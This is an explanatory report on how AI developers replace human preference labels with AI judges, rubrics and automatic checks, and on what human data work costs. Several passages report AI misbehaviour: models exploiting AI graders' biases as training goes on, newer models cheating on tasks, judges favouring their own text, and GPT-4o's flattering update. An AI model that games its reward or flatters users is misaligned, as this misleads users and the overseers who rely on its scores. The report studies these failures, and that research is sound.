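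Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, trains the model with automatic checks where they exist and has it judge its own work elsewhere, such as on research reports. *Kimi K2* (2025) calls the second method a "self-critique rubric reward". Moonshot also keeps training the model as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, to stop its judgement from drifting. This should help if skill at spotting a wrong sum carries over to spotting a poor report, but it may not carry over. A model that judges itself could also miss the faults it tends to produce.

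Rubrics are also useful for tasks with answers that a program can check. A program that checks only the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but a rubric can penalise a false step. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones did better than either alone.

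### Sending only the doubtful labels to people

Instead of replacing annotators altogether, a developer can ask them only about the pairs that an AI judge probably got wrong. The difficulty is finding those pairs without having people look at everything. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a paper mostly from Microsoft, do it by looking for labels that don't fit with the rest:

1. A language model labels every pair.
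2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels.
3. They compute how far the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and rank the pairs by this gap.
4. Pairs with a large positive gap fit the general pattern, so they keep their labels.
5. Pairs with a large negative gap contradict the pattern so strongly that the researchers reverse the label without asking anyone.
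6. People label pairs starting just above that group, where the AI judge's label is likely to be wrong but the right answer isn't obvious.
7. The researchers train a new reward model on the corrected data and repeat the process.

They set the boundaries where the ranked gaps stop falling steeply. If that happens at a gap of 2.5, they automatically keep labels above 2.5 and reverse those below −2.5. A pair at −2 would go to an annotator.

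Xu and colleagues matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human annotation on two public datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries. At $5 per pair, human labelling for a set of 100,000 pairs would then cost about $32,500 instead of $500,000. The real saving would probably be smaller, because people would label the hard pairs, which should take longer to judge.

The procedure catches inconsistent mistakes better than consistent ones. If the AI judge tends to pick longer answers, the reward model will too, and the resulting mistakes will appear among the pairs with the largest positive gaps, where the procedure doesn't search for errors. The automatic reversal could also change a correct label because that label favoured a short answer. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top of the ranking, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data, or under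 100 pairs out of 100,000. This check would reveal an AI judge that had badly misinterpreted the task, but it could easily miss a bias that affects a few labels in every hundred.

They also report that models trained on their labels did better than models trained on the full set of human labels. They attribute this to careful selection of the training pairs, which is plausible given how noisy human labels are.

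### What developers disclosed in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 show that developers now build post-training around reinforcement learning in separate fields and give preference labels a minor role. The table draws on Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, in which Lambert and his former colleague at the research institute Ai2 review the main reports.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Main stages after initial imitation training |
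|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Flash v2 | Xiaomi | January | about six specialist models, merged into one |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January | reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and tasks that use tools |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February | reinforcement learning for reasoning, then tool use, then general ability |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | April | more than ten specialist models, merged into one |
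| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | June | more than ten specialist models, merged in two rounds |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | June | three specialist training runs, combined, then a final run |

The merging step in three of these models is itself a way to train without new human labels. The general model writes a response, and the specialist for that field (its "teacher") scores every token of it. In a common version that Lambert describes, the score is

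A = log π_teacher − log π_student

where each π is the probability that the model in question gave to the token. If the student gave a token a 10% chance and the teacher would have given it 50%, the score is ln 5, or about +1.6, and the student becomes more likely to write it. A response of 500 tokens gets 500 scores this way, whereas a human comparison yields a single choice. But the teacher has to get its skill from somewhere, so the need for tests, rubrics or people moves to the earlier stage in which the developer trains the specialists.

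Developers also combine substitutes for human labels. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly by having a judge look for common bugs and insert hints into the model's work. The model then learned to behave as though it had received the hints.

The stages in the table don't show how many human labels each developer bought. On Interconnects, Lambert guesses that developers still use some human preference data but that AI-generated data plays a much bigger part, and says that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers adds that developers who still use preferences usually include them as one reward among several.

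Most of these reports come from developers that release their models for others to download. Less is publicly known about the companies with the strongest models. Lambert writes that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, and in 2024 OpenAI described rule-based rewards as a method for chatbots in production. It is unclear from this what share of today's training depends on either method. Nvidia has disclosed more about its human data. Several of its Nemotron models used a mixture of AI feedback and human preference labels from Scale AI.

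### What each method still needs from people

The table compares the methods by the cost of each additional judgement, once the developer has written the instructions and tested the judge. The human price is Lambert's 2026 estimate, except in the RLTHF row, which assumes $5 per human label. The speeds are rough and exclude set-up time.

| Method | Human work that remains | Cost of one more judgement | Speed |
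|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference labels | every comparison | $1 to over $10 | about a week per batch |
| Constitutional AI | principles, many of the prompts, helpfulness labels, final tests | under 1 cent | hours for a large batch |
| Rule-based rewards | the policy, a few hundred labelled responses, a helpfulness reward model | several short AI judgements | during training |
| Tests and known answers | problems with answers or tests | computing time only | usually seconds, much longer for large software tests |
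| Rubrics | criteria or reference answers, unless a model writes them | one AI judgement, or one per criterion | during training |
| RLTHF | labels for 6–7% of pairs | about 33 cents on average | days per round, because people must answer |

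## How well AI judges match human judgement

An AI judge's rate of agreement with people does not reliably predict how well it will work for training a model, so researchers have tried several kinds of test. The cheapest is to count how often the judge picks the same response as a human annotator. A more expensive test is to train one model on the judge's labels and another on human labels, then ask people which model's responses they prefer. The most demanding is to keep training a model against the judge for a long time and see whether the model keeps improving or only its score does.

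### The first careful comparison

Bai and colleagues trained a model on AI labels in 2022, but they did not compare those labels with human ones on the same task. Lee and colleagues made that comparison on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and replying harmlessly. Their human labels for the summaries came from 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had published. The labels for helpful and harmless replies came from separate Anthropic datasets, each with more than 40,000 comparisons.

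The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model. It labelled a pair of summaries in four steps:

1. The judge reads the instructions, the post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. It writes an explanation of which is better, considering coherence, accuracy and coverage.
2. It reads everything again with its explanation attached, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text.
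3. The researchers swap the two summaries and repeat both steps.
4. They average the two results.

Suppose the judge gives summary A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when A comes second. The average is 60%, so the label records a mild preference for A. A judge unaffected by order would give roughly the same figure both times.

Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest of the three PaLM 2 sizes in their experiments. They trained a second copy in almost the same way, using the original human labels. People then ranked about 2,000 sets of responses from the two trained models and the starting model, without knowing which model wrote each response. Three people ranked each set.

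The trained models tended to write longer responses, which people may prefer for their length alone. Summaries averaged 164 characters from the model trained with AI labels, 161 from the model trained with human labels and 132 from the starting model. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a curve relating a response's relative length to its chance of winning, and used it to estimate that chance for responses of equal length.

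| Result | As measured | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| **Summaries** | | |
| AI labels preferred to starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels preferred to starting model | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 47% |
| **Helpful conversation** | | |
| AI labels preferred to starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels preferred to starting model | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 52% | 50% |
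| **Harmless conversation: share of responses rated harmless** | | |
| Starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Human labels | 76% | 78% |
| AI labels | 88% | 91% |

People liked the model trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels about equally for summaries and helpfulness. On summaries, length accounts for more than half of each model's lead over the starting model, but it hardly changes the comparison between the two. The model trained on AI labels was clearly better on harmlessness.

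These results come from short texts written by a small model. On a fourth dataset, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after the researchers adjusted for length. Training on both kinds of label together was no better than training on human labels alone. When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed more run-on sentences from the model trained on AI labels and more invented details from the one trained on human labels, such as an age that was not in the post. In a blind check of 70 examples, however, the difference in scores was not statistically significant. The researchers recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law, where a biased judge could do serious harm.

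### What an agreement rate hides

With the instructions that worked best for each task, PaLM 2 Large chose the same response as the human annotator 78% of the time for summaries, 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues point out that people judging the same kind of summaries agree with one another 73–77% of the time. That comparison may favour the model, because they measured the 78% only on pairs where the annotator had been confident.

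Even a perfect judge would score below 100%, because some of the human labels are wrong. If an annotator is right with probability p and the judge with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If annotators are right 84% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with them 84% of the time, and a judge that agrees with them 78% of the time has an accuracy of about 91%. If annotators are right 95% of the time on the pairs they feel sure about, the same 78% agreement implies an accuracy of only about 81%. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether this judge is better or worse than an annotator.

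The harmlessness result shows that the agreement rate can be misleading. The AI judge disagreed with more than a quarter of the human labels, yet people rated the model trained on its labels as more harmless than the one trained on the human labels. Either many of the human labels it disagreed with were wrong, or the original annotators had a different idea of harm from the people who rated the finished models.

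Lee and colleagues also found that a much worse judge was almost as useful for training. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people only 62.7% of the time when labelling the summaries. People preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the large judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. After the adjustment for length, both figures were 59%.

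Lee and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on AI labels from the simplest instructions predicted 77.9% of human choices, while one trained on labels from the best instructions predicted 74.2%. Yet people preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning with the second reward model, which is hard to explain. They conclude that the only reliable way to assess a reward model is to train a model with it and ask people about the result, which is the slow and expensive step that automation is supposed to avoid.

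### Errors that more labels remove

A judge that is wrong in 37% of cases can still be useful if its errors are random. Let p be the chance that a careful person prefers response A, and suppose that the judge reports the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the responses contain. The chance that a label favours A is then

1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

If humans prefer A in 80% of comparisons and an AI judge reverses a random share e of 20% of the labels, A is preferred in 68% of the resulting labels. The preference for A is weaker, but it does not reverse as long as e is below one half. A developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to measure it equally well, or 2.8 times as many here, which adds little cost at under a cent per label.

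Suppose an AI judge consistently adds a full point to the score of the longer response. If response A is better by half a point but B is longer, the judge scores B half a point higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it then picks A only 38% of the time. Collecting a million more labels from this judge would make the estimate of that 38% more precise, but it wouldn't remove the bias.

Two AI judges might both agree with people on 80% of response pairs yet make different kinds of errors. Researchers can see the difference only by sorting the disagreements by type, or by training a model on each judge's labels and examining what it learned.

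Researchers can easily correct for position bias by having the AI judge compare each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the results. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position after the swap in 18% of cases, usually the first, while PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56% of cases and nearly always chose the second. When a judge chooses by position alone, its two verdicts contradict each other and the average is close to 50%. The developer then pays for a label that contains very little information, though it doesn't favour the worse response.

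Swapping the order of two responses doesn't remove an AI judge's bias towards length or style, because neither changes with the order. *HRLAIF*, a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts, swapping the order and asking the model to reason before giving its judgement. The researchers then had people check 500 pairs from each main category.

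| Type of prompt | Plain AI labels correct | Correct after checking against known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Open questions | 78% | same method |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% | same method |

The judge did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. It couldn't solve some of the problems itself, and it gave higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were right. The team fixed much of this by giving the judge the correct answer and having it first sort the responses into right and wrong. The judge then compared the reasoning only among the right responses, and the team treated all wrong ones as equally bad.

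A developer reading both papers in 2024 would have had good reason to use AI labels for short summaries and ordinary conversation, and equally good reason not to trust a plain AI judge with mathematics. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a cheap model even then, and current models solve those problems easily, so the 48% figure is out of date. The tendency to reward presentation matters more, because it can recur on any task too hard for the judge to check.

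An AI judge may also favour text that it wrote itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure the effect was real. If so, it matters most to a developer that trains a model on that model's own judgements, because the judge would reward the model for staying as it is.

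### Whether the feedback or the teacher deserves the credit

A model trained on AI feedback may improve simply because a stronger model was used in its training. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open projects first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on the preferences of GPT-4, which was much more capable. They asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the answers too.

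Researchers trained two versions of several openly available models on a fixed set of prompts from real conversations. The version with feedback imitated a teacher model's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the rest, GPT-4 chose between the model's own answer and the teacher's, and the researchers trained the model on those choices with direct preference optimisation. The other version imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without feedback. GPT-4 then compared each finished model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

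Adding GPT-4's feedback after training models to imitate GPT-3.5 raised their win rate by more than ten percentage points in most cases. But imitating GPT-4 without any feedback worked as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 also wrote the first-stage answers, its feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

A small simulation with 100 possible answers to a question, ranked from worst to best, suggests why. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on pairs of the student's answers teaches it to give its better ones more often, but very few of those reach the teacher's level, which the student reaches directly by imitating the teacher.

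This result weakens the case for much of the early enthusiasm about AI feedback, but it matters less to frontier developers, because a company that already has the best model has no better one to imitate. In the simulation, feedback can outperform imitation if the student sometimes produces answers above the teacher's usual level, but a person or a model then has to recognise them. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people find choosing between answers easier than writing one, while having a language model read two long answers can cost more than having it write one.

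In their helpfulness test, Lee and colleagues trained a copy of a model using the original as the judge. The original scored the copy's responses from 1 to 10, and these scores replaced the reward model. People preferred the trained copy to the original 66% of the time. Since the judge was the same model the copy started from, the gain must have come from the judging rather than from a stronger teacher.

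In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and also judged the finished models, with the same instructions and no human raters. This should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, so their failure to win is striking. But a model that imitates GPT-4 will sound like it, and if GPT-4 rates its own style more highly, that would raise the imitating model's score too. Human ratings of the models would have shown how far these effects cancel out.

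### What happens when training goes on for longer

Models learn to exploit AI judges just as they exploit reward models. A bias that would make a judge get only a few labels in a hundred wrong can come to dominate the model's behaviour, because responses that exploit it become more common with every round of training.

*HRLAIF* used human raters to evaluate this process. It trained one model on the plain AI labels and another on labels corrected with known answers. About 20 annotators, who did not know which model had produced which response, then judged whether each response to 240 new prompts was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and actually helpful, and whether it was better than the starting model's.

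| Model | Responses rated satisfactory | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | |
| Plain AI labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Plain AI labels, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Plain AI labels, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Corrected AI labels, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

By the middle of training on plain labels, people preferred the new model but were satisfied with it less often. Most of its wins came from prompts that both models had answered well, where the new one gave longer, better organised answers. On open questions, it won 85% of the time while the share of satisfactory answers stayed at 95%. On other prompts, the extra detail introduced mistakes. When asked for the next line of a famous Chinese poem, the model gave it and then added a long commentary that got the poem wrong.

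These differences are small. With 240 prompts, the fall from 62.9% to 58.3% is 11 responses, and the gain from the corrected labels is only 5. But average scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps on plain labels, while the model trained on corrected labels stayed at 47.3. The reward kept rising throughout. With more training, both models got worse, and the team expected GPT-4 as the judge to solve only part of the problem.

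This result also shows a weakness in the win rates that Lee and colleagues used. If raters mainly notice style, a model can win a comparison while becoming less accurate. This is much more likely with long answers on unfamiliar subjects than with short summaries of a post that the rater has just read.

Reward models trained on human labels have the same problem. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models trained on human or AI labels often ended their summaries with extra full stops or spaces, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to raters.

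There is less public evidence about the current models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement. By contrast, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both could be right, since a model can follow the rules of a task and still write to please its grader.

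### Choosing between research proposals

Judging is hard for an AI when a task has no answer key and experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes such a test, built at Anthropic from AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a colleague and revised the scores.

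Before these discussions, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Discussion helped only when they also felt sure of their scores. Agreement with other researchers on those high-confidence judgements was 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the label on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs.

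The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none of them was clearly better than guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so their broader ability had not carried over to this task.

Looking for the causes, Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the models of 2026 still have position bias, at least on a task this hard. When both proposals answered the same question, the models often judged them by how well they answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. When shown examples of past judgements, the models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher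 tended to like.

On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. Much of its shortfall would then come from one identifiable mistake, which better instructions might fix.

The 60% figure warrants caution. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the pairs overlap because they draw on only 50 proposals. The human figure is also uncertain: agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had had the resources to form a considered opinion.

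The way Baig and colleagues chose the proposals probably made the test harder for AI judges too. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote about 80 proposals, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI graders, reduced these to three. This removed the proposals that an AI judge could easily recognise as weak and left differences that AI graders had missed or given little weight. A developer that trains a model against an AI judge faces much the same problem, because the judge becomes less useful as training removes the differences it can detect.

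The test also measures whether a model can predict what researchers prefer, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead. Models and human experts designed a series of experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and the same AI programmer did all the coding. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

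Designing an experiment and seeing the outcome is a different skill from rating a proposal on paper, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the TASTE test. But the contrast suggests that low agreement with experts doesn't prove poor judgement. A developer that can measure results may not need the experts' opinion at all, but in much of AI safety research it can't measure them and can only check the AI judge against people.

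Good labels for such work are expensive. Based on the schedule in Baig and colleagues' paper, the ten researchers spent about 90 hours reading and discussing to produce 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour of expert time per pair. At $150 an hour, each label would cost about $150. This supports the view that expert feedback is scarce, though most of the money goes on getting the experts to agree. A single expert's first opinion would have cost less but been hardly better than chance.

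### When the human signal is the biased one

Defenders of AI judges often point out that human labels are biased too. Annotators also reward length and confident presentation, and hiring more of them doesn't correct this. A developer can at least measure an AI judge's biases by running it thousands of times on altered versions of the same response, and can sometimes remove them with one change to its instructions.

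ChatGPT's users can give any response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and these ratings are about the cheapest human feedback available. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was an extra reward based on users' ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour more agreeable responses. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

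Users who clicked thumbs-up presumably did like the responses, but their ratings were a poor guide to what would serve them well. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial of the new version with a small number of users also missed the problem. Both gave good results, but none of the tests OpenAI relied on for the release measured flattery directly.

The episode is therefore poor evidence for human feedback as such, but it is not evidence for AI judges either, since OpenAI did not report that any had detected the problem. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the favourable metrics and released the model anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to hold back future releases because of such impressions, even when the metrics look good.

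## Whether automation has lowered spending on human work

Companies that sell human work to AI developers are taking in more money than before, even though an AI label costs less than a cent and a human one costs a dollar or more. Mercor, whose finances are the best documented, sold more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Developers appear to have moved the money they saved on comparisons to other kinds of human work. It is less clear whether spending on people has kept up with spending on computing, and the best-known estimate comparing the two has serious problems.

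### The claim that data costs more than computing

Zhu and Kang estimated that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. For human data, they added up the estimated revenues of the main vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they added up the reported costs of training six leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

The two totals don't cover the same activity. A vendor's revenue includes everything it sold that year, to any customer, for any model or test. The computing total, as Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes, covers only the final training run of each of the six models, and leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs as well as the cost of building data centres. Their ratio therefore can't be used to work out how a developer divides its budget between people and chips.

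The revenue estimates are uncertain too. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million for Scale AI's 2024 revenue. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put it above $1.4 billion. If Zhu and Kang used Bloomberg's figure in their total, substituting the higher one would raise their ratio well above 3.1.

Their growth estimate is much harder to believe. They found that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold. If the vendors earned $2 billion between them in 2024, an 88-fold rise would mean they earned about $23 million in 2023, hardly more than the $10–20 million that Interconnects estimates for post-training Llama 2 alone.

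Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. But Mercor was too small in 2024 to have much effect on a total that included Scale AI. Even in March 2025, Mercor's annualised revenue was only $100 million, according to TechCrunch figures repeated by SiliconANGLE (2025). The number 88 may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates. If so, a start-up that grew from $1 million to $100 million would count as much as a company many times its size, and the average would not be an estimate of how fast total spending grew.

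They also estimate data costs for two models whose developers published the amount of training data. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning and $500,000 of computing. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. At the same assumed price, its data would cost 167 times as much as the computing.

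These estimates assume that people made the data from scratch, and neither developer necessarily paid that much. Zhu and Kang point out that even if the estimates were ten times too high, the data would still cost about 3 and 17 times as much as the computing. That margin allows for a true cost of $10 per example, but not for problems taken from old exams and programming contests, like those DeepSeek used for R1, which cost it almost nothing.

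### What the vendors earn

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives a better view of recent spending because its reporters saw Mercor's financial documents in July 2026. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on.

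*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of the same documents by 茄子 (2026), adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which implies that they received roughly $410 million in six months, or just under $16 million a week. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports a similar figure that Mercor itself disclosed in May: more than $14 million a week to over 30,000 people, an average of about $470 each. At $50 an hour, that is a little over nine hours' work a week, so most of them probably had other jobs.

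Dina (2026) cautions in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the headline figures are gross revenue, which includes money Mercor passes on to contractors. This matters to investors, but gross revenue is the more useful measure of spending on human work because it is what customers paid.

The table lists the available figures for the three largest vendors. An annualised figure scales up recent sales to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than revenue over the past twelve months.

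| Vendor | Period | Revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | about $870 million | Bloomberg, quoted by Zhu and Kang |
| Scale AI | 2024 | over $1.4 billion | Kourabi and Patel |
| Surge AI | January 2026 | close to $1 billion, annualised | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Mercor | March 2025 | $100 million, annualised | TechCrunch, via SiliconANGLE |
| Mercor | September 2025 | over $450 million, annualised | TechCrunch, via SiliconANGLE |
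| Mercor | first half of 2026 | $614 million | company documents seen by The Information |
| Mercor | June 2026 | over $2 billion, annualised | Foody, via Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* |

Mercor's growth overstates the growth of the market because some of its new business came from Scale AI. Several developers largely stopped buying from Scale after Meta took a 49% stake in it in June 2025. The two companies together took in between $0.9 billion and $1.5 billion in 2024. Mercor's sales ran at an annual rate of $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026, and over $2 billion in June. Even if Scale had lost all its customers to Mercor, spending at the two vendors would have been higher by June 2026 than in 2024, though by far less than Mercor's own growth suggests.

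Vendor revenue also leaves out spending on people whom developers hire directly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has employed its own annotators from the start. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI is building an internal team to rely less on vendors and avoid paying their margins. If that works, vendors could lose revenue while OpenAI pays for just as much human work.

### What OpenAI budgets for data

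According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, leaked forecasts show that OpenAI expects to spend $500 million on training data "this year" and only $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article presents the forecast as new, but Weinberg (2024) reported it for The Information in October 2024, in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, so the $500 million was for 2024. That figure may also include licences for books and news articles, in which case the amount for human work was smaller.

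*AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* reports that OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion that year on data and model training combined. By that estimate, OpenAI was spending about five times as much on the rest of its training as on data. This is nearly the reverse of what Zhu and Kang found, probably because the $3 billion covers far more than final training runs. The two OpenAI figures come from separate leaks and may define training costs differently.

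OpenAI's training costs have since grown quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* describes a 2025 forecast of more than $9 billion for training that year and up to $19 billion in 2026. To keep data at a sixth of training costs, OpenAI would have had to spend about $1.5 billion on it in 2025 and $3.2 billion in 2026.

Mercor sold about $361 million of work in 2025, less than 2% of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development that year. The OpenAI figure comes from audited accounts reported by the Financial Times and summarised in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified*. Mercor has other customers and OpenAI has other vendors, so this comparison doesn't establish what share of its budget OpenAI spends on human work. But the known figures suggest that developers are spending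 more money on human work, but a smaller share of their budgets.

Neither the efficiency view nor the scarcity view fully explains this result. Spending on people has probably grown much more slowly than training budgets, which fits the efficiency view. But the scarcity view is supported too, because this spending has probably still grown in dollars and has certainly moved towards specialists.

### From choosing answers to building tasks

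At first, Scale AI employed large numbers of people to label text and images. It gradually brought in better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). These contractors spend much of their time making the material that automatic methods require. Kourabi and Patel report that contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them, usually on contracts of at least three months.

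Some Mercor projects divide this work between writers and reviewers. A writer produces a prompt, a rubric and any files the model will need. A reviewer then approves the task, sends it back for changes or rejects it. After that, an AI judge can do the scoring. Mercor has said AI scores on its APEX tests matched human reviewers 89% of the time.

A single task can take a lot of work. In March 2026, Mercor and Cognition, which makes an AI programming tool, released a set of software problems called APEX-SWE. 周 describes how an engineer makes one of its fault-finding tasks:

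1. The engineer starts from a real fault and its repair in a project on GitHub.
2. They write 500 to 1,000 lines of log entries for a system that is running normally, and hide 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them.
3. They set up the chat messages, monitoring tools and software that someone investigating the fault would have.
4. They supply a reference repair, and tests or a rubric decide whether the model has fixed the fault.

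Developers also want records of work that people have already done. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and the data vendor Handshake asked contractors to upload documents, spreadsheets and code from past or current jobs, each with the original request from a manager or client. The companies preferred complex work that had taken a long time.

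Other suppliers build simulated workplaces, which the industry calls environments. Programmers copy a website such as DoorDash so that a model can practise ordering food. Kourabi and Patel say that such a copy often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. More elaborate environments imitate Slack, Gmail or Salesforce, and professionals in each field supply the tasks that models carry out in them.

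Environments, tasks and rubrics can still be useful for the next model, unlike labels on the current model's responses. They may therefore be better value for money, but a developer also doesn't have to buy the same ones twice.

This change can raise a developer's costs even when people make no comparisons. Suppose a human label costs $5 and takes five minutes, an AI label costs 1 cent, and an expert writes a rubric in two hours for $300. The table compares three ways of producing a million labels.

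| Method | Cost of labels | Cost of rubrics | Total | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People make every comparison | $5,000,000 | none | $5.00 million | 83,000 |
| AI makes every comparison, experts write 20,000 rubrics | $10,000 | $6,000,000 | $6.01 million | 40,000 |
| AI makes every comparison, experts write 5,000 rubrics and models write 15,000 | $10,000 | $1,500,000 | $1.51 million | 10,000 |

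In the second row, spending rises by a fifth while the amount of human work falls by half. Spending stays above the original $5 million only if experts write at least about 16,700 of the rubrics. If models write most of them, as in the last row, both spending and human hours fall.

### Who has lost work

The move to experts most clearly hurt general annotators at xAI. In September 2025, the company dismissed about 500 people, a third of the team that trained its chatbot, Grok. According to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*, xAI eliminated most of its generalist roles, and staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts. At the same time, the company announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.

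*Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (Entrepreneur, 2025) reports that xAI had added about 700 people to the annotation team since February. Unless many others left, the team was still larger after the cuts than at the start of the year. But the promised growth in specialists may not have lasted. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that xAI paused this hiring in mid-2026 and links the pause to regulation and market conditions, though the report is unconfirmed.

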